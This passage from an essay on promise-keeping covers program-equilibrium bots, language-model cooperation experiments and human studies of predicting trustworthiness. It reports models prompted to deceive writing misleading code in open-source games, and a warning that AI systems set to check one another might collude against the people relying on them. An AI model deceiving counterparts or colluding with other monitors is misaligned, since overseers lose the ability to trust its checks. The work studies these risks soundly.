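| A program that always cooperates | 2 | 3 |

The two programs act differently only when they meet an unconditional cooperator. An unconditional cooperator would cooperate even with a defector, so it fails the reciprocal cooperator's extra test, and the reciprocal cooperator defects against it and scores 3.

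A traveller built this way would pay a driver who stops only for people who will pay, but cheat one who gives everybody a lift. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic, in which keeping promises gains nothing when h = f. An agent can therefore always keep its promises to suspicious people and still exploit generous ones.

### Program equilibrium

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz added readable programs to a standard game. Each player submits a program that receives the text of the other player's program as input and then chooses an act for its player. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

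The program in his main example cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching, even though cooperating would be a mistake in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. It is also an equilibrium for both players to submit programs that always defect, so readable programs make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it.

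*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the same trick to papers from the 1980s by R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard (a different Howard). It calls the program "CliqueBot" because the program cooperates only with its own clique, the programs whose text is identical to its own. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) points out that two such programs will defect against each other if one contains an extra, irrelevant comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. One could give the program a list of acceptable texts, but then its author would have to decide in advance whom to trust, and the program would not be judging anyone's procedure.

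### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues have the program search for a proof instead of comparing texts. Their "FairBot" cooperates if it can prove, in a standard formal system for arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as the system proves only truths, no other program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

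Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious. Each defects unless it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so it may seem that both searches must fail.

1. If there is a proof that one of the programs cooperates, the other cooperates. This follows from their code.
2. A proof that both cooperate would include a proof that each of them does. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both do cooperate.
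3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself.
4. Step 2 has this form, with "both programs cooperate" as P, and the system can prove it by examining the code. So the system can prove that both cooperate. Each program finds a proof, and they cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem, applied here, uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L is provable, both programs cooperate." Suppose L is provable. The system can then also prove that L is provable, and from these two results it can prove that both programs cooperate. By step 2, they do cooperate. So if L is provable, both programs cooperate. This is L itself, so we have proved L. Since L is provable, both programs cooperate.

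The theorem also limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture. If a system could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, it is true", it could prove the hypothesis whether or not it was true. FairBots avoid this difficulty because their code makes them cooperate once they find the proof, so finding the proof makes its conclusion true.

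A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch considers a FairBot that checks only proofs of up to k characters. If k is too small, two such programs find no proof and defect. He proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that the two programs cooperate once k is large enough. He reports that the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen try the question without hints all got it wrong at first, as did he.

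Critch's result also covers programs with different code, provided that each program cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and searches through longer proofs when the other program is longer. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) has since formalized this kind of reasoning in Lean, software that checks proofs mechanically, although some of its results still depend on open questions about proof length.

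FairBot cooperates with programs that always cooperate, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste. Before cooperating, their PrudentBot also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets a payoff of 3, as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator does. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

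PrudentBot needs a stronger formal system for the extra test. To show that FairBot defects against a constant defector, one must show that there is no proof that the defector cooperates. An inconsistent system could prove that the defector cooperates, so one has to assume that the system is consistent, and no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

### Cooperation by simulation

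A program could instead run the other program and copy what it does. If two programs both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and they never finish. Caspar Oesterheld found a way around this in 2019, which he describes in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without running the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against his own and copies what the other program does.

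Suppose ε is 0.05 and two copies meet. Each simulation has a 5% chance of ending the chain by cooperating outright, so a chain takes 20 runs on average, and the probability that it goes on forever is zero. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one simulating it copies that, and so on back to the original programs, so both cooperate.

A constant defector has only a 5% chance of being met with cooperation, so its expected payoff is 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.10, while a cooperator gets 2.

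| Opponent | Opponent's payoff | Payoff of Oesterheld's program |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates, or is a copy | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperates half the time at random | 1.55 | 1.475 |
| Always defects | 1.10 | 0.95 |

In general, a defector expects 1 + 2ε, so with these payoffs ε must not exceed 1/2. A smaller ε reduces what a defector can gain but makes the procedure take longer to run. At ε = 0.01, a defector expects only 1.02, but two copies need 100 runs on average to reach a decision.

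An opponent can't gain by cooperating only in simulation, because it receives the same input there as in the real game and can't tell the two apart. This resembles Critch's argument about the traveller who might exist only in the driver's imagination, but it doesn't require the program to wonder about its situation or care what happens to anyone.

Oesterheld also shows that his program and FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that Oesterheld's program will, and Oesterheld's program provably cooperates if FairBot does. A proof that Oesterheld's program cooperates would therefore make FairBot cooperate, and then Oesterheld's program would too. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with Oesterheld's program, because that program doesn't always defect against a constant defector. If PrudentBot accepts a proof that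 the other program defects against one at least 95% of the time, the two cooperate when ε is 0.05. CliqueBot defects against all of these programs.

### When all one can see is a resemblance

Programs can seldom read each other completely. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues let each program see only one number, a noisy measure of how much the two programs differ. In their simplest example, each player submits a threshold, and that player's program cooperates if the difference it sees between the two thresholds is no larger than its own threshold. Each program sees the true difference plus its own random error between 0 and 1.

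If both players submit a threshold of 1, the true difference is zero and both always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers her threshold to 0.75 to defect more often. The true difference is now 0.25, so her program cooperates when its error is at most 0.5, which happens half the time. The other player's program cooperates when its error is at most 0.75, which happens three quarters of the time. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, as in the paper, she expects 2.75 instead of 3. With 3, 2, 1 and 0, she would break even. Her defection rate rises by 50 percentage points and the other player's cooperation rate falls by 25, which corresponds to α = 1/2 in Capraro and Halpern's condition for translucent players.

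The paper proves that a suitable measure of difference can support every cooperative outcome that full transparency can. But when two randomly initialized programs each learned by responding to the other, they generally ended up defecting. Programs reached partly cooperative equilibria if they were first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random programs.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and a score, from 0% to 100%, for how similar the other player was. They collected ten decisions from each model at each score. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected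 at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but not at all at higher scores.

Many of the models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating then has the higher expected payoff when the score is above 50%. In a few responses, the model assumed instead that a player who didn't make the same choice would make the opposite one, which raises the threshold to 75%. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker that it couldn't influence, as causal decision theory recommends.

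The two studies pose different problems. A player who submits a different threshold changes the measured difference, so she has an ordinary causal reason to stay similar. Kundu and colleagues gave the models a score that was already fixed, so defecting would not lower it. A model that cooperates for its own benefit therefore has to treat its choice as evidence about the other player's choice, as people do when they argue for cooperating with an exact replica of themselves.

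Kundu and colleagues also found that some models responded to scores that were pure noise, and that three cooperated to some extent even when told that the score was unavailable. When models judged similarity from another model's written reasoning, they consistently rated themselves highly similar to it. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence that they can recognize a partner that will cooperate. A promise-breaker could exploit a model that trusts it because of a meaningless score.

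### Whether the program shown is the one that runs

Program equilibrium assumes that someone runs the programs the players submitted. If a player could show CliqueBot and then run a constant defector, he would get a payoff of 3. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, observes that in the source-code model programs can be transparent to one another in a way that humans can't. But a trader who receives source code from a stranger still has to find out whether the stranger will run it.

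If a swap goes undetected with probability f, and the other program defects when it detects one, the cheat expects 3f + (1 − f) = 1 + 2f. This is more than the honest player's 2 if f is above 1/2, which is the hitchhiker's threshold with h = 1, G = 2 and k = 1. A trusted third party could prevent swaps by running both programs itself, but it would then be helping to guarantee the promise from outside, much as a court does.

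Duclaux and colleagues study what happens when a program has only partial information about the program it is playing against. For example, it might be able to question the other program without seeing its code, or know only that both come from the same company. In their model, a program receives a probability for each program it might be facing. If it always receives the same probabilities, it learns nothing, and the game reduces to the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In their experiments, more transparency increased both how much cooperation equilibria could sustain and how much evolved when successful programs spread. They present this partly as a warning, because AI systems that are supposed to check one another might cooperate against the people relying on them.

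### Language models as readers

Working out what an arbitrary program will do from its code is difficult, even when the code is genuine. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs of any kind received each other's code. The top three programs didn't use this code and played at random. Language models can instead judge what a program will probably do, without proving it or running the program.

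In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had a model read 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. They also obscured the code by replacing variable names and strategy names such as "Tit for Tat" with meaningless strings.

| Model | Answering at once | Reasoning first | Reasoning first, names obscured |
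|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | – | 87.6% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7% | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.4% | 80.1% | 72.2% |
| Mistral Small | 40.2% | 79.7% | 73.9% |

The models were therefore not just recognizing famous strategies by name. They made more mistakes on programs that used randomness. If both kinds of error were equally common, an accuracy of 87.6% would be enough to make keeping promises profitable in the trust game, where the threshold is 75%, but not with a loan of 100 that is worth 110 to the borrower. The test also covers only how a program treats an unconditional cooperator, while an agent reading the program to decide whether to cooperate needs to know how the program will treat that agent.

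Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs and play them against each other. Each match had ten stages. At every stage after the first, each copy could study its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own, and the two programs then played ten rounds. They told some copies only to maximize their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive whenever it helped.

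The deceptive copies tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote code meant to mislead, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. When the researchers used the average payoffs to simulate which type would spread, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over in the prisoner's dilemma, depending on the starting mix. In a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid and can harm each other by taking the wrong colour, the plain payoff-maximizers took over.

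This is weaker evidence than it appears that reading each other's code leads agents to cooperate. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they settled on simple strategies that respond to the opponent's earlier moves, and such strategies can sustain cooperation without reading any code. The model could still study the old programs between stages, but the experiment doesn't show that cooperation depended on this. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of programs, and credits Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with the idea.

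Glass lets agents read each other's strategies in ordinary English instead of code. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum equally with the other or keeps all of it. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' strategies and applies the dictator's. Each strategy plays both roles against every strategy, including itself. Because the model applies the same text that the other side sees, no player can show one strategy and use another.

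"Mirror", a strategy that shares with anyone who would share with it, won a tournament of nine strategies. Eight of the nine, including Mirror itself, shared with Mirror. Only one shared with "Selfish", which always keeps everything and came last. When Mirror met itself, its rule allowed either sharing or keeping, as with the two imitators, and the language model chose to share.

Four strategies took everything from "Generous", which always shares. One of them, "Cooperation coalition", does this on purpose because unconditional generosity supports selfish players. "Chivalry" treats other strategies as they would treat an unconditional cooperator, so it shares with Generous and takes from the coalition. The coalition came second and Chivalry third, but both results depend on which other strategies Glass entered. Generosity supports exploitation when many players are selfish, but strategies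 that exploit the generous score worse when there are many protectors like Chivalry.

Glass replaces proof, which is certain, with a reader that can handle differences in wording but sometimes gets a strategy wrong. With Glass's payoffs and a sum of 60, a player loses about five times as much when a dictator wrongly refuses to share with it as when it wrongly shares with someone else. A conditional cooperator that writes its strategy unclearly can therefore lose more from other players' misreadings than from its own.

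## How well people predict promise-keeping, and whom they trust

People have less information about each other than programs that can read each other's source code. A driver who stops for a stranger can look at his face, listen to his voice and question him for a few minutes. Psychologists and economists have tested how much people can learn from such cues, mostly by asking them to predict whether someone else will cooperate in a game played for money.

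### Strangers who talk before they play

Frank's theory of conscience depends on honest people being recognizable, and he and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether they are. In *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), they had 99 students who didn't know each other talk for half an hour in groups of three. The students knew they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two in their group, so anyone who meant to defect had a reason to seem cooperative. A player got $3 for defecting against a cooperator, $2 if both cooperated, $1 if both defected and nothing for cooperating with a defector. Each student also predicted what the other two would do.

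The students cooperated in 146 of 198 decisions. Their partners had predicted cooperation in 130 of those cases, but also in 31 of the 52 cases where the student defected. If a prediction of cooperation counts as passing the test, the share of cooperators who pass, h, is 0.89 and the share of defectors who pass, f, is 0.60, a ratio of 1.5. Suppose that when a partner doesn't trust a player, both defect and get $1. Being trusted raises a defector's payoff from $1 to $3 and a cooperator's from $1 to $2, so the ratio would have to exceed 2 for cooperators to earn more than defectors. If everyone had trusted exactly those they expected to cooperate, cooperators would have averaged $1.89 and defectors $2.19. A player who cooperated even with partners who distrusted him would have averaged $1.78, because those partners would have defected and left him with nothing.

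Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, dispute how Frank and his colleagues measured success. The students were right 76% of the time, compared with 65% for someone who predicts cooperation equally often but at random. Always predicting cooperation would have been right 74% of the time, and Belot and colleagues conclude that by this standard the students did no better than chance. This is a fair objection to using overall accuracy, but it matters less for promises, because a listener who trusts everybody has h and f both at 1 and gives nobody a reason to be a keeper. The students' predictions did favour keepers, but not by enough to give people that reason.

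In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three similar experiments and pooled the results with those from Frank's experiment and two others, by Brosig (2002) and by Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt (2012). In all six, students talked for 10 to 30 minutes in groups of two to four before playing. They measured the accuracy of predictions by the odds ratio, h/(1 − h) divided by f/(1 − f), which equals 1 if predictions carry no information. The counts from Frank's experiment give an odds ratio of 5.5.

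| Study | Predictions | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig, reanalysed | 394 | 2.58 | 1.67 to 4.00 |
| First new study | 168 | 0.90 | 0.47 to 1.73 |
| Second new study | 167 | 2.19 | 1.03 to 4.64 |
| Third new study | 283 | 4.00 | 1.69 to 9.50 |
| All six studies | 1,368 | 2.19 | 1.34 to 3.57 |

The study that found no effect used the largest groups, so its players may have had less chance to observe each other. In the third new study, players learned afterwards what their partners had done, which gave them some reason to protect their reputations. Without that study, the pooled odds ratio falls to 1.99.

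An odds ratio of 2.19 limits which pairs of h and f are possible. A listener with this ability who believes 80% of keepers will also believe 65% of breakers. His h/f is then 1.24, so keeping promises is worthwhile only if k is below 19% of G. If he becomes stricter at the same odds ratio and believes only half of keepers, he believes 31% of breakers, and the limit on k rises to 37% of G. With G at 100 and k at 40, he would have to disbelieve more than half of all keepers before keeping promises was worthwhile. Even with the first listener, the traveller dying of thirst has good reason to be a keeper because his fare is only 0.1% of what he gains, but someone asking a stranger for a loan does not have good reason to be one.

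Sparks and colleagues left out players who had told their partners they would defect. The partners believed them in every known case, since nobody has a reason to lie about planning to defect.

### Sixty-nine game-show finals

Belot and colleagues used a Dutch television show in which two finalists each chose to share or grab a pot of money. Two sharers split it, a lone grabber took it all, and two grabbers got nothing. The median pot was €1,683. The researchers showed recordings of 69 finals to 169 people, mostly students, who estimated the probability that each finalist would share, both before and after the finalists spoke to each other. Participants earned more for accurate forecasts.

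Observers' forecasts of sharing were 7 percentage points higher for finalists who shared than for those who grabbed. The forecasts were better than chance, but hardly any use for deciding whom to trust. When the researchers counted a forecast above 50% as a prediction of sharing and one below 50% as a prediction of grabbing, the observers were right 52% of the time.

The observers were much better at estimating the average rate of sharing. Finalists shared 43% of the time, and the observers' mean estimate for the show as a whole was also 43%. But their forecasts for the particular people they watched averaged 52%, so they seem to have judged those people nicer than finalists in general. *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016) likewise found that people's beliefs about average cooperation closely tracked the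 actual rates, which ranged from 23% to 60% depending on the payoffs. So people seem to be better at estimating r, the share of keepers, than at telling keepers from breakers.

Some of what the observers did notice could not help partners reward people for keeping promises. The observers correctly expected women to share more often than men, though they guessed a difference of 8 points when the real one was 19. But a finalist's sex doesn't depend on whether she will share or grab, so a partner who trusted women would give no individual woman a reason to share.

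The host sometimes surprised a finalist by asking whether he was going to share, and all but one of those asked said yes. Belot and colleagues report that observers could then tell truth from lies, and call this the "Columbo effect", after the television detective who always asks one last question. On average, forecasts rose by 10 percentage points for finalists who answered truthfully and fell by 4 for those who lied. But the forecasts had started much lower for the truthful finalists, at 43% against 56%, and they ended almost equal, at 53% and 52%. Only about five finalists answered truthfully. The observers may have been correcting mistaken first impressions, and their final forecasts would not have helped a driver tell the truthful finalists from the liars.

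### Faces and small talk

Listeners do worse when they have only a face to judge. In *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022) paid students to decide whom to trust, or to predict who was trustworthy, from photographs. Neither the decisions nor the predictions were related to how the people in the photographs had behaved. Slepian and Ames (2016) describe earlier findings as mixed. *The role of facial cues in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced* (2024), a study that used a prisoner's dilemma, reached the conclusion stated in its title.

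Slepian and Ames suggest that faces could become informative about honesty because people who look honest may be treated as honest all their lives and come to live up to it. Even if this is right, a stranded traveller's face, like the badge of a religious order, would be evidence of his honesty but would give him no reason to pay.

Schniter and Shields (2024), in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, filmed students just before they chose in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Raters around the world saw the videos, photographs, only the players' gender, or no images or labels. They guessed each player's first choice, then guessed the second after learning the first round's outcome. The paper reports better-than-chance prediction, but the players would play the same partner again, which gave them a reason to cooperate that the man in the desert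 doesn't have.

In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected During Small Talk With Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013), students chatted face to face in threes and learned only afterwards that they would play a prisoner's dilemma. They couldn't predict one another's choices better than chance. Two other groups watched the conversations on video. Only the group that didn't know about the game came close to beating chance, and it did so reliably only for players of the opposite sex. Other researchers had proposed crossed arms, leaning back, and touching the hands or face as signs of a defector, but none of these predicted the players' choices.

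The accurate predictions come mostly from people who met in small groups and already knew what they would be deciding. Manson and colleagues argue that letting players discuss the game beforehand changes the task from detecting defectors to detecting liars. A listener weighing a promise needs to detect liars. The driver doesn't need to know the traveller's general character if he can tell whether this answer to "Will you pay?" is true.

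People are poor at detecting lies, however. Belot and colleagues cite a review in which non-professionals averaged about 54% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. If both kinds of error are equally common, h/f is 1.17, and keeping promises is worthwhile only if k is below 15% of G. Secret service agents and others with training do better. The hitchhiker story has a fictional Paul Ekman who is right 99% of the time, but observers in a 1991 study by the real Ekman and Maureen O'Sullivan beat chance by 3 percentage points.

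### What a promise adds

A listener might learn more from a promisor's words than from his face. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) tested this in *Promises and Partnership* with a game similar to the one in the desert. The listener can refuse to deal, leaving both players with $5. If she trusts the promisor, he can either take $14 and leave her nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gives her $12 unless it comes up 1. If she gets nothing, she can't tell whether he took the $14 or rolled a 1. In some sessions, the promisor could first send her a handwritten note.

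Notes from promisors to listeners raised the share of promisors who chose to roll from 44% to 67%, and the share of listeners who trusted them from 56% to 74%. When both players got $7 if the listener refused, notes raised rolling from 25% to 49% and trust from 23% to 47%. Notes from listeners to promisors did not make promisors any more likely to roll.

Every promisor had to choose whether to keep his promise before learning whether the listener trusted him, so the results show how often listeners trusted keepers and how often they trusted breakers.

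| If the listener refuses, each gets | Keepers trusted (h) | Breakers trusted (f) | h/f | h/f must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 21 of 28 (75%) | 10 of 14 (71%) | 1.05 | 1.8 |
| $7 | 15 of 24 (63%) | 8 of 25 (32%) | 1.95 | 2.33 |

Breakers earned more on average than keepers in both versions: $11.43 against $8.75 when the alternative was $5, and $9.24 against $8.88 when it was $7. These groups are too small to give precise values of h and f. In the $5 sessions without notes, listeners had nothing to read, yet they happened to trust 45% of keepers and 64% of breakers.

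The listeners could have predicted better by paying more attention to whether the note contained a promise. Of the 48 people who promised to roll, 79% did so, compared with 33% of the 43 who did not promise. Listeners expected rates of 64% and 51%. The game-show observers made the same mistake. Finalists who volunteered a promise to share did share 73% of the time, compared with 28% of the time for those who promised nothing, but a voluntary promise raised observers' forecasts by only about 5 points.

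Perhaps these listeners were wise to be cautious, because anyone can make a promise. The next table treats the promise itself as the test, so h is the share of keepers who promised and f is the share of breakers who promised. Its last row comes from *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008), which reports an experiment in which most players promised.

| Setting | Share who promised | Keepers who promised (h) | Breakers who promised (f) | h/f |
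|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game show, voluntary promises | 33% | 56% | 15% | 3.7 |
| Trust game, $7 alternative | 49% | 83% | 16% | 5.2 |
| Trust game, $5 alternative | 57% | 64% | 43% | 1.5 |
| Vanberg's experiment, same partner | 80% | 85% | 69% | 1.2 |

The games differ in other ways, but promises are least informative where nearly everyone makes them. If every breaker promised, h/f could not exceed 1. A promise is informative only as long as some breakers don't make one, either because they don't bother to or because they don't like to lie. It is also among the easiest cues to copy once listeners reward it. The game-show finalists didn't reward promises, since whether one of them promised had no relation to what the other then did.

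Making promises take more effort may not help people judge whom to trust. Bradley (2024), in *Real-effort and Communication*, found that listeners trusted promisors more often when the promise had taken more effort to send. But these promisors were not significantly more trustworthy, and when asked directly, listeners did not believe they were.

Promises also seem to work best when the choice is simple. *Miscommunication in an Investment Game* reports that free-form messages made no difference on average in a game with many possible choices and suggests that players misunderstood one another more easily.

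### Keeping one's word, or not letting someone down

Charness and Dufwenberg attribute the effect of promises to "guilt aversion". In their account, a promise to roll makes the listener expect more, and the promisor keeps it because he knows this and would feel guilty about disappointing her. In their data, promisors who rolled believed that listeners expected more of them. But a promisor who has already decided to roll may assume that others expect it of him, so the decision could have caused the belief.

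Vanberg separated the promise from the expectation by switching partners. He had 192 students in Jena exchange short messages in pairs for eight rounds, with a new partner each time. In each round, he then picked one member of the pair at random to choose between taking €14 and rolling the die, on the same terms as before. Half of these players kept the partner they had talked to, while the other half got a new partner and could read what someone else had promised that person. The recipients didn't know whether they had been switched, so they expected just as much either way.

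| | Same partner | New partner, who had received a promise | New partner, who had received none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player had promised to roll | 73% rolled | 54% | 52% |
| Player had not promised | 52% rolled | 54% | 56% |

If people rolled in order not to disappoint expectations, they should have rolled as often for a new partner who was relying on someone else's promise as for a partner they had made a promise to. Players estimated the two partners' expectations at 0.76 and 0.80, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet they rolled no more often for the new partner who had received a promise than for one who had received none. Vanberg concludes that people prefer to keep their own word, whatever the other person expects.

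Players were switched at random, so the fall from 73% to 54% is good evidence that it matters whether they face the person they made the promise to. Conversation alone does not seem to explain the fall, because players who had talked without promising were no kinder to the partner they had talked to than to a stranger.

The distinction matters to a listener because, if promisors were only avoiding disappointment, a driver who looked doubtful would give the traveller an excuse not to pay. On Vanberg's account, the driver's doubt doesn't excuse the traveller, but the driver shouldn't expect the traveller to feel the same obligation towards a stranger who later comes to collect the fare.

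*Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* questions whether promises make people trustworthy. In its trust game, promisors who promised were more trustworthy than those who didn't, even when nobody delivered their messages. But when the researchers allowed messages and ruled out promises, average trustworthiness didn't fall. Perhaps trustworthy people are more inclined to promise. In that case, a listener can still learn something about a person from their promise, but extracting one from a reluctant traveller won't make him keep it. This agrees with the results from the game show, where finalists who promised at the host's request shared only 26% of the time, no more often than those who promised nothing.

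*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a rerun of Charness and Dufwenberg's game under a double-blind procedure, designed to remove the influence of promisors' concern about what the experimenter would think. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals. Many people therefore keep promises that nothing enforces, even though the experiments that measured h and f suggest that they would often earn more by breaking them.

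### Cooperating without checking the price

A listener may also judge how someone makes decisions. If you ask a friend for help and he says yes before you explain what it involves, you will probably trust him more than if he first asks how long it will take. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking*, offer a model of why this might be reasonable.

In each round of the game, the first player receives a sealed envelope that contains the size of her temptation to defect, which is usually small and occasionally large. She can look inside before she decides whether to cooperate. The second player sees whether she looked and whether she cooperated, then either continues the relationship or leaves.

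Suppose cooperation earns her 1 per round and there is a 90% chance of another round, so the relationship is worth 10 to her. Defecting earns her 2 in four rounds out of five and 20 in the other, or 5.6 on average. If she doesn't look, she does better by cooperating, because 10 is more than 5.6. If she looks and finds 20, she does better by defecting. Her partner gains 1 whenever she cooperates and loses 10 whenever she defects, so he loses an average of 1.2 per round with a partner who defects only when the temptation is large. He should therefore leave as soon as he sees her look, even if she goes on to cooperate, and this gives her a reason not to look.

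This depends on future interaction, so it doesn't make promises credible between strangers who will never meet again. It also requires the second player to see whether the first player looked. But it explains why a listener might care about a promisor's reasoning as well as his record, since he may have cooperated only because he has not yet been offered enough to break his word.

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested the idea in *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness*. In one experiment, people decided whether to help someone at a cost to themselves, and could first find out the exact cost if they chose. In another, the researchers measured how long people considered the cost. In both experiments, participants then played a trust game with a partner, who in some cases could see how they had decided as well as what they had decided.

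People were more likely to help without checking what it would require, or without pausing, when their partner would see how they had decided. Partners trusted them more than people who had calculated before helping, and they were in fact more trustworthy. Helping without calculating therefore somewhat distinguished people who would keep a promise from those who would break it, even though people did it partly to be seen. It may be a less reliable sign when there is more to gain from breaking a promise, because someone who plans not to repay a large loan could help without checking and still come out ahead.

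### People who follow rules

Deontological moral views hold that some acts are wrong whatever their results, while consequentialist views judge an act by its results. *Inference of Trustworthiness from Intuitive Moral Judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) compared how much people trust holders of each view. Participants read about people who had given opposite answers to dilemmas such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five others. Across five studies, they rated those who refused to sacrifice one person for five as more moral and trustworthy, preferred them as partners, and trusted them more in economic games.

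In *Trust, Trolleys and Social Dilemmas*, Bostyn and Roets (2017) confirmed the main result with similar experiments they had been running independently. They also tested whether people who gave deontological answers deserved the trust. These people contributed more than others in a public goods game, where each member of a group can pay into a common fund, but they were no more trustworthy than anyone else in trust games. The trust game result is the relevant one for a driver choosing between two travellers, and it suggests that their answers about trolleys would not help him choose.

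One explanation for the preference is that people who follow rules are easier to predict. Turpin and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Search for Predictable Moral Partners*, with 1,988 Americans and 81 Dani people in Papua. Participants judged people who would sacrifice one to save five as both less predictable and less moral than those who wouldn't. When the researchers made the people who would sacrifice one seem more predictable, participants no longer judged them less moral. So predictability accounts for at least part of the preference, although participants were judging character, not deciding whether to hand over money.

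Another explanation is kindness, since someone who would push a stranger off a bridge might do the same to you. In *The Costs of Being Consequentialist*, Everett and other colleagues (2018) separated two halves of consequentialism. These are willingness to harm a person for the greater good and impartial concern for everyone, such as helping a larger number of strangers instead of a family member. Participants consistently trusted people less for being willing to cause harm. They also disliked impartiality in a friend or a spouse, but not in a political leader.

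In a later study of almost 24,000 people in 22 countries, *Moral Dilemmas and Trust in Leaders during a Global Health Crisis* (2021), Everett's team found that people trusted leaders less for endorsing harm to some for the sake of others, but more for endorsing impartial help. Both views are consequentialist, so a simple preference for leaders who follow rules over leaders who weigh results would not explain the difference. What people want seems to depend on the relationship, since they want a leader to care about everyone but a friend to put them first.

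A promise is more like friendship in this respect, because the listener wants the promisor to give the listener's claim special weight. A traveller who cares equally about everybody might promise a driver $1,000 for a ride, then decide at the cash machine that the money would do more good in a famine. He is kind, and a driver who knew his principles could predict exactly what he would do, but he would still break his promise. The driver would do better to take a cold man who pays his debts because he always has.

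## Choosing a decision procedure that others can read

A traveller who often needs lifts benefits from being someone who pays his debts. He still has to work out what that means when a promise turns out to be ruinous, or when he knows a secret he never promised to keep. Hardly anyone at the roadside can estimate h and f for each stranger and keep faith only when the ratio favours it, and a driver who noticed the traveller trying might well drive on. He needs a rule that he can follow without much calculation and that other people can recognize.

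### Acting as if everyone knew

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2016), in *Integrity for consequentialists*, suggests a decision procedure for people who judge acts by their results. He picks the option whose consequences he likes best, but in evaluating each option he pretends that choosing it "causes everyone to know" that he is the kind of person who chooses it.

At the cash machine, the traveller saves $1,000 by walking away. Under Christiano's rule, he must also count what he would have lost if the driver had known he would do this. He would have lost his life, so he pays. The rule also applies where nobody has promised anything. If you are tempted to pass on a friend's secret, you count the loss if she had known that you would, since she would probably never have told you. You decide as if you didn't yet know whether she would tell you, even though she already has.

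In effect, an agent that follows this rule assumes it is transparent, with h at 1 and f at 0, so it keeps a promise whenever k is smaller than G. Real listeners are less accurate. A listener who believes 80% of keepers and 65% of breakers is about as good as the students in the experiments. With that listener, and with G at 100 and k at 40, an agent expects 48 if it keeps its promise and 65 if it breaks it. So following the rule leaves the agent 17 worse off on average, unless its choice also affects something else.

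### What a listener's beliefs rest on

Christiano thinks the choice usually does affect other things. He grants that his future decisions don't magically influence what people expect of him now. But their expectations come from several ordinary sources, and he argues that each gives him a reason to act with integrity.

| Source of the listener's belief | How the agent's choice bears on it |
|---|---|
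| Past dealings with the agent | The listener remembers this choice next time |
| Past dealings with similar people | The choice affects how she treats them, and they tend to choose as the agent does |
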